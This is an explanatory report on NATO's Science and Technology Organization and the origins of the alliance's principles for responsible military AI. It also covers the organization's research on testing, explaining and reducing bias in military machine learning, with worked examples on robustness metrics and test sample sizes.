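# NATO's Science and Technology Organization and the alliance's principles for responsible military AI

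## NATO's science organization and the six principles

On 21 October 2021 the defence ministers of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a military alliance that now has 32 member countries, agreed on its first strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The strategy centres on six Principles of Responsible Use, which are commitments about how NATO and its members, the Allies, will develop and use AI in defence. AI was one of seven technologies the Allies had prioritised (NATO, 2021). The others were quantum-enabled technologies, data and computing, autonomy, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies, and space. Each was to get its own strategy with the same ethical approach.

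NATO also has a research body, the Science and Technology Organization (STO), through which member and partner nations do joint defence research. Its scientists had been working on AI for about a decade when the ministers met, so their findings may have shaped the principles. This is hard to establish from the public record, because the published summary of the strategy does not mention the STO. Working out what the scientists contributed requires knowing how research gets from the STO to NATO's leaders and what the principles commit anyone to do.

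### How the STO works

NATO created the STO in July 2012 by merging its Research and Technology Organization with its undersea research centre. The STO's earliest predecessor was an advisory group on aerospace research, formed in 1952 under the physicist Theodore von Kármán.

The Science and Technology Board governs the STO and reports to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political decision-making body. The board's national members make its decisions. They are typically responsible for their countries' defence research budgets and programmes, according to the STO's *STO at a Glance* (2022).

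The Chief Scientist chairs the board, serves as the senior scientific adviser to NATO's leadership, and runs the Office of the Chief Scientist (NATO Science and Technology Organization, *Mr Steen Søndergaard*, 2025). Bryan Wells held the post from July 2019 to the end of June 2025, according to the website Seawaves. He was therefore in office when the ministers adopted the AI strategy and when NATO revised it in July 2024. Steen Søndergaard, who had directed Denmark's defence research centre, took over on 1 July 2025. The North Atlantic Council appointed him for three years on the board's recommendation (NATO, 2025).

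The Office of the Chief Scientist is at NATO headquarters in Brussels. Its staff pick out recent research results relevant to decisions at headquarters and encourage the committees and staffs there to use them. Findings from STO studies most likely reach the people who draft NATO policy through this office.

Most of the NATO Science and Technology Organization's (STO) research happens in its Collaborative Programme of Work. Nations volunteer experts, whose employers at home continue to pay them. NATO pays for little beyond coordination by a support office in Paris. In a 2019 leaflet, the STO estimated that nations spent 500 million euros a year on the programme, while NATO's budget provided 6.6 million to support it. A study of explainable AI, for example, goes ahead because several countries want one and will lend people to it.

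Committees of national experts, most of them called panels, divide the programme by subject. The two most relevant to this report are Information Systems Technology (IST), which covers command and control as well as information systems, and Human Factors and Medicine (HFM), which covers the health, protection and performance of people in operations. Each activity has a code made of its panel's initials and a number, such as IST-169 or HFM-330. Some activities are workshops, symposia or lecture series, but much of the sustained research comes from research task groups, teams of national experts that usually run for three years and then publish their results. One group's work may lead to another's. For example, the Applied Vehicle Technology panel's AVT-239 studied ways to steer aircraft with blown air instead of moving control surfaces, and AVT-295 followed to demonstrate the technology.

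The STO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation, in La Spezia, Italy, has its own scientists and two research ships. Its funding comes entirely from customers, the largest of which has been Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that defines the alliance's requirements for military capabilities. The centre's work includes AI, for instance in networks of autonomous vehicles that find and identify naval mines.

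None of these bodies makes NATO policy, which member governments set by consensus. A task group's report is written by whichever experts their nations lent to it. The STO's *NATO Chief Scientist Report* (2022), which reviews the organization's AI research from 2010 to 2021, carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the official position of NATO or of individual governments. The STO's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* has a similar notice, which describes the report as "considered advice" to leaders. An STO group's recommendation to test AI within a defined use therefore does not commit NATO to such tests. If NATO's principles do include that commitment, this does not by itself show that their drafters had read the group's report.

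The programme has grown since the strategy's adoption. The STO ran 301 activities in 2021, 44 per cent of them related to at least one emerging or disruptive technology, according to its *2021 Highlights*. The most recent figures come from an STO job advertisement, *Vacancy notification Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air)* (2026), which lists about 460 activities under eight committees, with more than 5,000 scientists and engineers taking part. An older NATO web page gives more than 6,000, so the headcount is best treated as approximate. The STO is also setting up new groups to carry results to the people who develop military capabilities, which suggests that its managers think too much research stops at publication.

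In June 2025 defence ministers endorsed a new Science and Technology Strategy for the whole alliance, with three goals: "Anticipate & Invest", "Safeguard & Protect" and "Orchestrate & Energise". NATO (2025) listed promoting the Principles of Responsible Use under the second goal, along with protecting researchers and their information from foreign interference.

### What the AI strategy is for

The full text of NATO's 2021 AI strategy is not public, as Kaushik (2021) noted in *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy* a month after the strategy's adoption. Outsiders still must rely on the summary NATO put online.

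The strategy has four aims. The first is to give NATO and the Allies a foundation for leading by example and encouraging responsible development and use of AI in defence. The second is to speed up AI adoption and make it a normal part of how the alliance develops and delivers military capabilities, while improving interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and equipment to work together. The third is to protect and monitor NATO's AI technologies and its ability to innovate, which includes putting the principles into practice. The fourth is to identify and guard against malicious uses of AI by states or others.

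The first two aims are in some tension, since testing and documentation take time and a military in a hurry may see them as an obstacle. NATO presents the principles as a help to adoption. They are meant to give NATO and the Allies a coherent approach and so make interoperability easier. An army that knows how its partner tested a piece of software, for example, has more reason to act on the software's output. Søndergaard took the same line in an interview, the NATO Defense College's *NATO's Chief Scientist* (2025), where the stated goal of NATO's principles for AI and biotechnology was "accelerating their ethical adoption". Whether the principles speed up adoption depends on how much work it takes to meet them.

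### The six principles

NATO and the Allies commit to following the principles at the various stages in the life of every AI application they develop or consider for deployment. The principles cover all types of AI, from office software to targeting aids. NATO gives no worked examples in the summary, and applying the principles to a particular system takes some interpretation. Suppose an army wants software that scans drone video and flags vehicles. An analyst checks the flags and passes the important ones to a commander.

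Lawfulness means that Allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law, "as applicable". Which law applies to the drone software depends on who is using it and when. In a war, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, so a commander could not treat the software's flag on a vehicle as proof that it is a lawful target. If border guards ran the same program in peacetime, human rights law, particularly the right to privacy, would matter more. The developer would want legal advice on each intended use early, because that advice affects which categories the software should report and how long it should store the video.

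The second principle, responsibility and accountability, calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. To meet it, the army would have to settle in advance who approves the software for use, who confirms or rejects a flag, and who decides what to do about a confirmed one. If a strike then hit a bus that the software had flagged as a military truck, investigators would know whom to question, and none of those people could simply blame the software. The public text does not specify how much care is appropriate, so it leaves open whether an analyst who spends two seconds on each flag is exercising enough judgment. Kaushik listed "appropriate levels of judgment and care" among several phrases that need explaining.

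The explainability and traceability principle has a similar qualifier, saying that applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent". NATO's listed means include review methodologies, sources and procedures, together with verification, assessment and validation by NATO or by the nations. (In engineering, verification usually means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking that it serves its users' purpose.) Traceability is easier to provide than explainability. The developer keeps records of the training video, model versions and test results, and the software logs every flag with the video frame that triggered it, so that investigators can later reconstruct what the analyst saw. It is less clear whether the analyst must also be able to find out why the software identified a particular shape as a vehicle. Image-recognition models do not normally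 produce such explanations, and the word "appropriately" could be read as requiring them or not.

Reliability is the most concrete of the six principles. An AI application must have explicit, well-defined use cases, and its safety, security and robustness are subject to testing and assurance within those use cases for as long as it is in service. Robustness here means how well a system keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings differ from those in its training. One means NATO names is certification under NATO or national procedures, in which an authority formally finds that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use.

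The developer would first write down the drone software's intended use, such as daytime video from a certain range of altitudes over temperate farmland. Testers would then measure how many vehicles the software misses under those conditions and how often it raises a false alarm. If the commander moved the drones to a snow-covered region in winter, the testers would have to start again, because the old results would not cover the new use. A software update could also make new tests necessary. NATO expects hostile states and groups to look for defects in Allied AI, and ties protection against such interference to this principle. It recommends security certification requirements for AI, with threat analysis and audits that "stress-test" a system. The testers should therefore also try to fool the software, for example with camouflage or decoys.

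Governability requires the army to use the software for its intended function, with appropriate interaction between people and the machine. The army must also be able to detect and prevent unintended consequences, and to intervene when a system misbehaves, for instance by disengaging it or switching it off. The analyst would need a display that gives enough time and information to reject a flag. Someone would have to watch for signs of trouble, such as the number of flags tripling overnight with no change on the ground. An off switch is of little use to a unit that has let go of the people who used to watch the video, so a commander would have to keep enough of them in practice. The principle, in its public form, does not require a person to approve every action a system takes.

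The last principle, bias mitigation, commits Allies to proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in the development and use of AI and in data sets. Elsewhere in the summary, NATO mentions bias against individual traits such as gender and ethnicity. Software that looks for vehicles records neither, but it could still treat communities unequally. If most pickup trucks in the training video belonged to militias, a later version that ranks vehicles by threat might rate farmers' pickups too high. The developer could catch this by comparing error rates across regions and vehicle types. Bias in use is harder to detect from the laboratory. If a commander sends the drones mostly over one district, most flags will come from that district, however good the software is.

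NATO also promised to carry out appropriate risk or impact assessments before it deploys AI, and gave its planned AI test centres the job of developing best practices for the Allies. In October 2022 it set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO describes as the focal point of its efforts to govern the responsible development and use of AI.

The principles do not have the force of law because NATO cannot make law, as Søndergaard noted in the interview. The Allies agreed on them by consensus, drawing on national approaches and on work in international forums. In the summary, NATO calls them a baseline for Allies and acknowledges that some countries already have their own principles. They do not affect or replace existing national or international obligations, so a country can hold its drone software to a stricter standard than NATO's, and no country can use the principles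 to excuse ignoring a treaty. The summary contains no penalty for an Ally that falls short and no mention of lethal autonomous weapons. Kaushik counted NATO's position on these weapons among the main things left to clarify. Since the principles apply to all types of AI, they must cover such weapons, but it is unclear from the public text whether a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human approval could ever meet them.

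## How NATO's scientists informed the 2021 strategy and its 2024 revision

Steven Hill, who stepped down as NATO's legal adviser in 2020, wrote that year in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* that the alliance had no agreed policy on military AI and was at an early stage of discussing one. Several Allies already had their own principles. France had three: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the responsibility of human commanders. The US Defense Department had five, which required its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hill worried that governments might use the same terms without agreeing on how to apply them to a specific military system, and that such disputes could hamper joint operations.

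Hill credited Allied Command Transformation with leading NATO's work on AI up to then, citing informal workshops it held in 2018 and 2019. The essay does not mention the STO, which suggests that the policy talks did not start from the STO's findings. This is weak evidence, since Hill was a lawyer writing about policy and had no particular reason to survey research.

In November 2020, NATO published an article by the deputy head of its Innovation Unit, the policy team at headquarters that worked on AI before and during the writing of the strategy. The deputy head took a definition of AI from the STO's *Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040*, one of a series of reports in which the Office of the Chief Scientist looks twenty years ahead. The report defines AI as the ability of machines to do things that typically require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions.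 The article shows that, in this case at least, the policy team used the STO's work. But the definition was not original to the STO, as it matches the one in the US Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy almost word for word.

For the principles, the deputy head drew on some Allied governments' public commitments on lawfulness, responsibility, reliability and governability, and on eleven guiding principles from UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Together these offered "a baseline for further consultations among Allies". The deputy head also borrowed a scheme from the RAND think tank that sorts military AI by how controlled its surroundings are and how much harm a failure could do. Personnel software is at one end and the control software of unmanned vehicles at the other. The public text of the 2021 strategy has one set of principles for all systems, though the scheme might have led to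 stricter ones for riskier systems. The article cites no STO research apart from the Trends report.

### What the STO advised on in 2021

The STO gave NATO's leaders a good deal of advice in the months before the ministers met, most of it on other matters. The organization reports that in February 2021 it ran an online table-top exercise with over 180 participants from across NATO and from the military staff of the European Union. Over two afternoons, sixteen groups worked through military scenarios to see what difference emerging technologies would make. The Office of the Chief Scientist briefed several headquarters bodies on the results, which also informed the analysis behind NATO's plan for adopting such technologies. The exercise dealt with the effects of new technologies in operations, not with rules for using them.

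In March a headquarters committee known as the DPRC gave the STO four assignments: a review of its research on autonomy, a review of its research on quantum technology, a report on "weak signals" (early hints of technologies that may matter later), and a contribution to an overview of what rival states were developing. None of the assignments was to advise on AI principles. The autonomy review was the closest, because autonomous vehicles usually rely on AI and the STO had studied how people supervise them. The final report combining all four was due in early 2022, after the strategy's adoption, though the committee may have received the autonomy review earlier.

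Bryan Wells, then Chief Scientist, also gave a public briefing on AI that year at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In its notice of the event, CSET listed "informing ethical and policy considerations" among the uses of scientific research, but did not mention NATO's draft principles. A public talk was unlikely to influence a text that diplomats were negotiating in private.

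Ulf Ehlert, head of strategy and policy in the Office of the Chief Scientist, took up ethics more directly in *Why our values should drive our technology choices*. Ehlert argued that technology does not follow a path of its own. Customers, designers, investors, regulators and citizens want different things from it, and most people play several of these roles. Nobody can predict where their choices will lead, but everyone has some influence, usually indirect. If Ehlert is right, an alliance can reasonably decide how it wants to use AI before the technology is mature, which any set of principles requires. But the argument would support almost any set, and gives no reason to prefer governability, for example, to a rule that a person must approve every strike. The essay is undated, so it cannot show what the Chief Scientist's staff were saying before October 2021.

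In July 2021, NATO announced that it was finalising the strategy and that principles of responsible use would be at its core (NATO, 2021).

### Where the wording came from

STO research may have shaped the principles, or it may have provided background knowledge for a text that the Allies wrote. The wording suggests that the text came from the Allies, and from one of them in particular.

The governability principle that the US Defense Department adopted in February 2020 requires the department to design AI to fulfil its intended functions. The department must also be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Nine months later, the Innovation Unit's deputy head explained governability in nearly the same terms, as an example of what "certain national principles" require. NATO's principle of October 2021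 covers intended functions, unintended consequences, and disengagement or deactivation in the same order. Two groups of drafters could easily have the same idea independently, but they would be unlikely to divide it into the same parts in the same order.

The other four American principles also have counterparts on NATO's list. "Equitable", for example, corresponds to bias mitigation, since the American text on it is about minimising unintended bias. The Defense Department's text also contains the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which Kaushik wanted NATO to explain.

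NATO's version, unlike the American one, makes lawfulness a principle in its own right, puts "explainability" beside traceability, and includes appropriate interaction between people and machines under governability. Any STO influence is most likely to be found in these differences. *Artificial Intelligence Review* (Granak, Reding and colleagues, 2022), the Chief Scientist's survey of the STO's work on AI, reports that STO groups had studied such interaction since the early 2000s, and that one that finished in 2018 concluded that AI in human-machine teams should be explainable. A drafter who knew that research might well have added "explainability" to the principles.

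Each addition has another likely source, though. Respect for international law comes first on France's list. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, to which most NATO members belong, included explainability in its AI principles in 2019. One of the eleven UN guiding principles, which the deputy head cited, covers human-machine interaction.

The publicly known division of labour at NATO is consistent with this. In an appendix, Granak and colleagues sorted NATO's bodies by their interest in AI. They put the Office of Legal Affairs and several divisions of the International Staff, NATO's civilian staff, under political and policy making, and the STO under research. *NATO and Artificial Intelligence*, an academic chapter on the alliance's policies, also treats NATO as helping Allied nations reach consensus, including on principles.

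The STO's *2021 Highlights*, a booklet meant to show how useful the STO is, does not mention any part in the principles. Its opening chapter on advice to leaders covers COVID-19, women in the armed forces and the March assignments. If the STO had written or substantially revised the principles of NATO's first AI strategy, that chapter would probably mention it.

The Chief Scientist's staff may also have commented on drafts that are still secret. National delegations may have consulted their own defence scientists, many of whom also serve in STO groups, and STO findings could have reached the text that way, as national positions. But there is no public record of either, and the wording can be explained without them. The Allies, above all the United States, provided the principles. The evidence shows at most that the STO gave the policy staff a definition and some general understanding of the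 technology.

### The Chief Scientist's review of 2022

The Chief Scientist's review of AI research came out in August 2022, ten months after the strategy, so it cannot have informed the 2021 text, although much of the research it covers could have. It was the fifth in a series by the Office of the Chief Scientist that summarizes STO work for officials who do not read the technical reports. In the foreword, Wells hoped that sharing the research would "guide NATO and its Allies" as they brought AI into their strategic thinking and their forces. Wells cited the strategy as a sign of how much AI mattered to NATO, but did not credit the STO with any part of the strategy.

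Granak and colleagues arranged the research under seven themes:

- advanced algorithms
- command, control, communications and computers
- "human-machine symbiosis", which covers how people and AI work together
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- predictive maintenance and logistics
- training, modelling and simulation
- unmanned vehicles

These are mostly military uses of AI, and none corresponds to a principle, so an official looking for what the STO had learned about bias would have to search all seven. A long annotated bibliography gives each activity's aims, methods and findings where these exist. Most of the full reports require a login for the STO's website, and a minority are classified at a higher level, so outsiders often have to rely on the summaries.

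Granak and colleagues end with a list of research challenges. They found only limited research on making AI robust and explainable and on verifying and validating it for military use. They noted that changes to input data can easily compromise machine learning, and that there was little work on adapting the development and testing of such systems to withstand manipulation. They also found that efforts to explain algorithms to users across the chain of command were limited, and that experts had not agreed on definitions of AI terms for military operations.

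NATO had thus committed itself to reliable and explainable AI when its own scientists saw large gaps in the knowledge needed to provide it. This is some further evidence that the drafters did not distill the principles from STO results. They could still have been responding to weaknesses that STO scientists had been pointing out for years, but engineers and ethicists outside NATO had been pointing them out too. The list better shows how much work the principles had created for the STO.

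### The horizon scan

By then the STO had begun a new project that would deal with the principles explicitly. In May 2022 it launched an AI horizon scan with the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCI Agency), which runs much of the alliance's information technology. A horizon scan brings experts together to assess a technology's current state and possible future. More than 80 experts from defence research institutes, industry and universities attended the opening workshop in The Hague, according to the NCI Agency's *NATO launches artificial intelligence strategic initiative* (2022). Wells said the aim was to have the best scientific expertise available to advise NATO, its Allies and its partners.

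Experts from NATO and from nine Allied and partner nations contributed to the scan. They were to judge what AI would mean for deterrence and defence over the next ten years. Their case studies included missile defence, electronic warfare, drone swarms and cyber defence, according to the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2022 Highlights*.

The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2023 Highlights* summarizes the findings. The experts took the principles as given and studied what applying them would require. They considered setting up coherent structures for managing data and AI through development, procurement and use, so that people remain accountable throughout. For software that flags vehicles in drone video, this might mean a single set of records showing who chose the training video, who accepted the test results and who approved the latest update. Without one, it might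 be impossible to reconstruct why the software missed a truck, even if each office knew its own part.

The experts also warned that AI can be hard to trace or explain, biased, and brittle, meaning that it works well until conditions change. They added that free data sets and targeted cyberattacks create further weaknesses, and that adversaries may not accept limits like NATO's. They recommended more AI training across the organisation and a continued commitment to putting the principles into practice. Although nine nations contributed, the published findings are very general, and most were already familiar from the debate on military AI. The full results may be more specific.

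More important for the drafting history, the experts then discussed their work with several NATO bodies, including the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which helps put the principles into practice. These discussions are documented contact between STO experts and the people handling the principles before the 2024 revision. No comparable contact is on record for 2021. There is no public record of what the experts told the board or whether the board acted on it.

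The STO also updated its forecasts in *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043*, by Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, which NATO's deputy secretary general launched in March 2023. The team surveyed the STO's network of scientists and, for the first time, used an AI tool that searches millions of articles and abstracts for signs of new developments. They expected military technology to become more intelligent, interconnected, decentralised and digital.

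### What changed in 2024

When NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, it kept all six principles and the four broad aims. NATO again published only a summary, which expands the list of desired outcomes from six to nine. Most of the changes concern new kinds of AI and how to apply the principles in practice.

The most obvious addition is generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and audio. NATO called it vital to use such technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". NATO also raised new concerns, including AI-enabled disinformation, AI's energy use, a possible shortage of good public training data, and accountability when people and machines work as a team. The emphasis on speed has continued. In March 2026, Kunertova argued in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that NATO's advantage would come from purposeful integration of AI across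 its digital systems, but warned that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

Generative AI is hard to reconcile with the reliability principle, which requires explicit, well-defined use cases. NATO distinguished narrow AI, built for specific tasks, from multi-purpose "frontier or foundation" models. An army could define and test one use for such a model, such as summarising intelligence reports, but it would then have to stop staff from using it to recommend targets. The public summary does not address this problem.

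The revision goes further than the original on testing. NATO now wants the main parts of an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation in place. It would draw on test centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO body that works with the private sector on new technology. Allied facilities should be able to determine whether an AI application can be used safely and in line with the principles. NATO also promised "360-degree monitoring" of trends in AI and data, and a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes.

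The 2024 revision overlaps with the STO's earlier work, but the overlap is weak evidence that the STO influenced it. The 2022 review had identified gaps in testing, the Trends reports monitor trends, and the horizon scan had stressed accountability. However, the Innovation Unit's deputy head had already called further work on testing and validation essential in November 2020, and the 2021 strategy had included test centres. Officials in 2024 would also have known about generative AI without a scientific adviser. The summary of the revision does not name the STO, even where it discusses joint AI research and the monitoring of trends, though it names DIANA, the NATO Innovation Fund, and the Science for Peace and Security Programme, which supports cooperation between researchers in Allied and partner countries.

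Wells also did not mention the revised strategy in the foreword to the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2024 Highlights*. The booklet describes an AI decision aid for commanders that an STO group tested in a NATO collective-defence exercise, where researchers studied operators' trust and mental workload. The trial is relevant to governability and took place in 2023, early enough to inform the revision, but NATO's published summary of the revised strategy does not mention it.

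The evidence that the STO influenced the strategy is stronger for the 2024 revision than for the 2021 original. The horizon scan covered the relevant subject and produced findings in time for the revision, and its experts met the review board. It probably had some effect on how NATO officials thought about applying the principles, though no sentence in the 2024 summary can be traced to it.

The strategy's influence on NATO's scientists is much easier to document than their influence on it. The horizon scan's experts worked from principles that ministers had already agreed, and NATO's 2025 science and technology strategy made promoting those principles part of its research programme.

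## Research on testing, explaining and certifying military machine learning

A machine learning program derives its behaviour from example data instead of following written rules that an engineer can read and check. A neural network, the most common kind of learned model, spreads what it has learned over thousands to billions of numerical weights, few of which mean anything on their own. Several years before ministers promised that NATO's AI would be reliable and explainable, STO groups were asking how to show that such a system deserves trust.

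### What STO groups found before the strategy

IST-160, a specialists' meeting run in 2017 and 2018, brought scientists and operational experts together to discuss AI and big data in military decisions. According to Granak and colleagues, its participants concluded that AI code had become too large and complex for formal analysis in a reasonable time. Formal analysis means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input. The participants also saw no clear way to verify a system that keeps adapting to new data. Once such a system changes, earlier test results describe a version no longer in use.

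Participants at the meeting judged that AI gave high-quality support only where the objects of interest had a well-defined signature, such as a particular shape. That description of AI's abilities is long out of date, but verification is still difficult because a model that handles more situations also has to pass tests in more of them. The participants recommended that people be able to step in, especially where a decision depends on intuition, but warned that this could slow the response. They added that outsiders could feed false data into a system and that such "poisoned" data is hard to detect.

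The research task group IST-144 (2016–2020) similarly concluded that better performance measurements were needed, since false alarm rates were high on the large data sets typical of defence and security. Teams from four countries built and demonstrated tools for searching large stores of images, video and text. The Dutch and Norwegian tools found objects, places and activities in images and video, the British tool extracted names and relationships from documents, and the American tool classified social media users as likely or unlikely to belong to a terrorist group.

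A hypothetical example shows why large data sets cause this problem. Suppose that 100 of a million social media users belong to a terrorist group, and that software classifies 99 per cent of members and 99 per cent of everyone else correctly. It will flag 99 members and about 10,000 other people. Only about one flag in a hundred will be right, even though a developer could truthfully advertise the software as 99 per cent accurate.

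IST-144 concluded that the military must prove robustness and accountability before it can trust machine-learning systems. The group used "accountability" to mean that decision-makers can document how a system works, and so show why it recommended a certain action from certain sensor readings. It expected the documentation to grow towards "non-human" complexity as systems became more complex. That would make accountability through record-keeping harder, because if the records are too long for a person to read, another program must summarise them, and someone must then test that program too.

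Participants in a further specialists' meeting, IST-173 (2018–2020), turned these worries into a research roadmap, published as a wiki so that scientists could keep it up to date. They recommended four research areas: robustness and accountability in machine learning, a common machine-learning architecture for NATO, better coordination of how AI systems are developed and fielded, and learning from unlabelled data. They also wanted decision-makers to be more aware of AI's legal, ethical and philosophical problems. They left open how to build trust in AI products, how to counter bias, and how much labelled data a given task requires.

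IST-144's argument became the rationale for a follow-on group, IST-169, which was to establish what makes an algorithm understandable to people and what lets it use context accurately. IST-169 was still working when the Chief Scientist's review appeared in August 2022, so the review describes the group's purpose but contains no results.

### Measuring robustness

The same argument appears in *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, which won the best paper award at IST-190, an STO symposium on AI in hybrid operations, which combine electronic, cyber and information operations. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR has published a report based on the paper. The paper's case for robustness and accountability matches the review's summary of IST-144 almost word for word, so the two do not count as independent support. The paper calls accountability "likely a future requirement"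 for military systems, and NATO's ministers made it a commitment in October 2021.

Engineers have several ways to measure a model's robustness. Ordinary accuracy, the share of test inputs a model gets right, reveals little about how it will handle inputs unlike those in the test. Testers can add noise, blur or fog to the test images and record how far accuracy falls, which measures how well the model tolerates degradation that occurs by chance. An adversary will look for the conditions that harm the model most, so testers also need to measure its worst-case performance.

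One such measure is robust accuracy. Let a test set contain n inputs x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and let f(x) be the label the model gives to input x. For a chosen limit ε on the size of a change δ,

R(ε) = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

R(ε) is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly and would still label correctly after any change up to size ε. When ε is zero, R(ε) equals ordinary accuracy. If a model labels 940 of 1,000 pictures correctly, but only 700 of those labels would stay correct after any change up to size ε, then R(0) is 0.94 and R(ε) is 0.70.

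The definition is hard to test because it covers "every" possible change, and nobody can try them all. Testers usually search for a harmful change, but they may miss one, so a search can make a model look more robust than it is. Formal methods can sometimes prove that no harmful change exists near a given input, which gives a figure that may understate the model's robustness. They work best on small networks and small changes. The true value lies between the two results. Civilian standards bodies treat the approaches separately. ISO/IEC, the joint standards work of two international organisations, has a 2023 standard on using formal methods to assess neural networks and has drafted another on statistical methods.

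Robust accuracy also depends on what counts as a small change. For images, ε usually limits how much the pixel values may change. Snow on the roof of a truck changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, but any analyst would still recognize the truck. A model could therefore have a high R(ε) and still fail to recognize trucks with snow on them.

Allies that want to combine their models have to agree on how to test them, or they could choose the wrong model by picking the higher score. If one country reports that its vehicle detector is 90 per cent accurate under random noise, and another reports 70 per cent under worst-case changes of the same size, the second detector may well be better, because its test was much harder.

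Common metrics are still not enough if two models are meant to check each other. If each model misses 5 per cent of vehicles in fog and their misses are independent, both will miss the same vehicle only once in 400. If both fail in the same patches of fog, perhaps because the two developers used the same training pictures, it could happen once in 20. Finding out requires running both models on the same inputs, so countries must share data. For a related reason, the STO group SAS-111 (2015–2018) recommended giving analysts and AI applications access to raw data as well as finished products, so that they could verify results.

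Another group, IST-163, studied the use of deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers, to defend computer networks. The NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Deep Machine Learning for Cyber Defense* describes how the group compared current practice with guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and assessed the limitations. The group also discussed how NATO countries could share methods, models and data. Using an existing standard means the Allies don't have to negotiate a new one, but civilian guidelines may not cover attacks by an opponent with a state's resources.

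### How much testing is enough

If nobody can prove that a system is safe, testers have to run trials and count failures. The following illustration is a standard calculation and does not come from an STO report. Suppose an army requires, with 95 per cent confidence, that its drone software fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want this chance to be at most 5 per cent when p is 0.001:

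0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A system that fails at least that often would pass such a test at most 5 per cent of the time. The number of trials rises in proportion to the strictness of the limit, so a limit of one failure in 100,000 uses requires about 300,000 trials without a failure. If testers allow one failure, they need about 4,740 trials for the original limit.

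The test can also reject good systems. Software that fails only once in 2,000 uses comfortably meets the requirement, but has about a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Its developer would probably have to pay for a longer test or build something much more reliable than the army asked for.

The trials must be independent, which is easy to get wrong with video. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames last 100 seconds and mostly show the same vehicles in the same light, so they count as a handful of trials at most. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test, as with the drones that moved to a snow-covered region.

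Testers need the "explicit, well-defined use cases" that the reliability principle demands so that they know which situations to sample and in what proportions. Without a defined use case, a failure rate of "once in 1,000 uses" has no clear meaning. Even a careful definition gives limited protection against an adversary, who can choose the rare conditions in which the software fails and create them repeatedly. Testers therefore need a worst-case measure as well as a failure count.

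Armed forces often have too little real data for thousands of trials, and IST-160 considered filling the gap with synthetic data. An earlier STO workshop, HFM-220 (2012–2013), shows the risk. Researchers there used machine learning to make a simulated opponent adapt during air combat training. They had no solid data on how real opponents behave and recognised that students might learn to fight the wrong enemy. Testing in simulation has the same weakness, since thousands of successes mainly show that the software works in the simulator.

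Failures are hard to count in language models because testers must first decide what qualifies as one. If a model summarises intelligence reports, an invented troop movement is clearly a failure, but whether a missing caveat is one depends on who reads the summary and what they do next.

### Explanations and the people who need them

The STO's scientists wanted explanations of AI for several groups. IST-144 focused on decision-makers who must justify acting on a system's recommendation. IST-160 focused more on ensuring that users understand AI's limits and keep exercising critical judgement, and it added that armed forces should explain their use of AI better to the public.

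Engineers, analysts and investigators need different explanations when a system flags something in an image. An engineer looking for a fault may want a map of the pixels that most influenced the flag. An analyst with a few seconds to spare needs to know whether the flag is likely to be wrong, which a pixel map may not show. An investigator working months later needs the records. NATO promises that applications will be "appropriately understandable", and what that requires depends on who has to understand them.

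The groups that asked for explanations before 2021 did not test whether these improve anyone's decisions. IST-144 demonstrated tools, while IST-160 and IST-173 were meetings. IST-158, a meeting connected to IST-144's work, came closest by recommending an experiment on how quickly and accurately analysts absorb different kinds of information from various displays. A later group, SAS-157, planned field experiments with intelligence professionals to measure the benefits of AI and automation in their work. These experiments could have included explanations, but explanations were not their subject.

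In a simple, direct test, researchers could show two groups of analysts the same set of flags, some of them wrong, and give only one group explanations. The explanations help if that group rejects more of the wrong flags without rejecting more of the correct ones. They could easily do harm, because a plausible explanation can make a wrong flag more convincing. An analyst who accepts every flag would score highly on a questionnaire about trust. IST-173 listed increasing trust in AI among its aims, but more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

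### Research on bias

STO groups said less about bias than about robustness. IST-158 listed bias, along with confidence and ethics, as an issue at every stage of analysing images and text, and IST-173 listed countering bias as an open question. In June 2022 the Office of the Chief Scientist and the Innovation Unit held a session on bias, so by then the STO's headquarters staff and NATO's policy staff were working together on the principle of bias mitigation.

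The American tool in IST-144, which labels people as likely terrorists, would have been a good subject for a comparison of error rates between groups. Such software could make more mistakes about speakers of one language than of another, particularly if its training data contained few ordinary conversations in the first. The review describes what the tool does but gives no error rates for different groups of users.

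Researchers would also have to decide what equal treatment means. If software is 99 per cent accurate for both members and non-members of a terrorist group, every innocent person has the same 1 per cent chance of being falsely flagged. But in a community of 100,000 people with 100 members, about 9 per cent of flags would be correct, compared with about 1 per cent in a community of the same size with 10 members. An officer who treats all flags alike would therefore be wrong more often about flagged people in the second community. Changing the software to make flags equally reliable in both communities would make its error rates unequal. NATO's promise to minimise "unintended bias" does not settle which inequality matters more.

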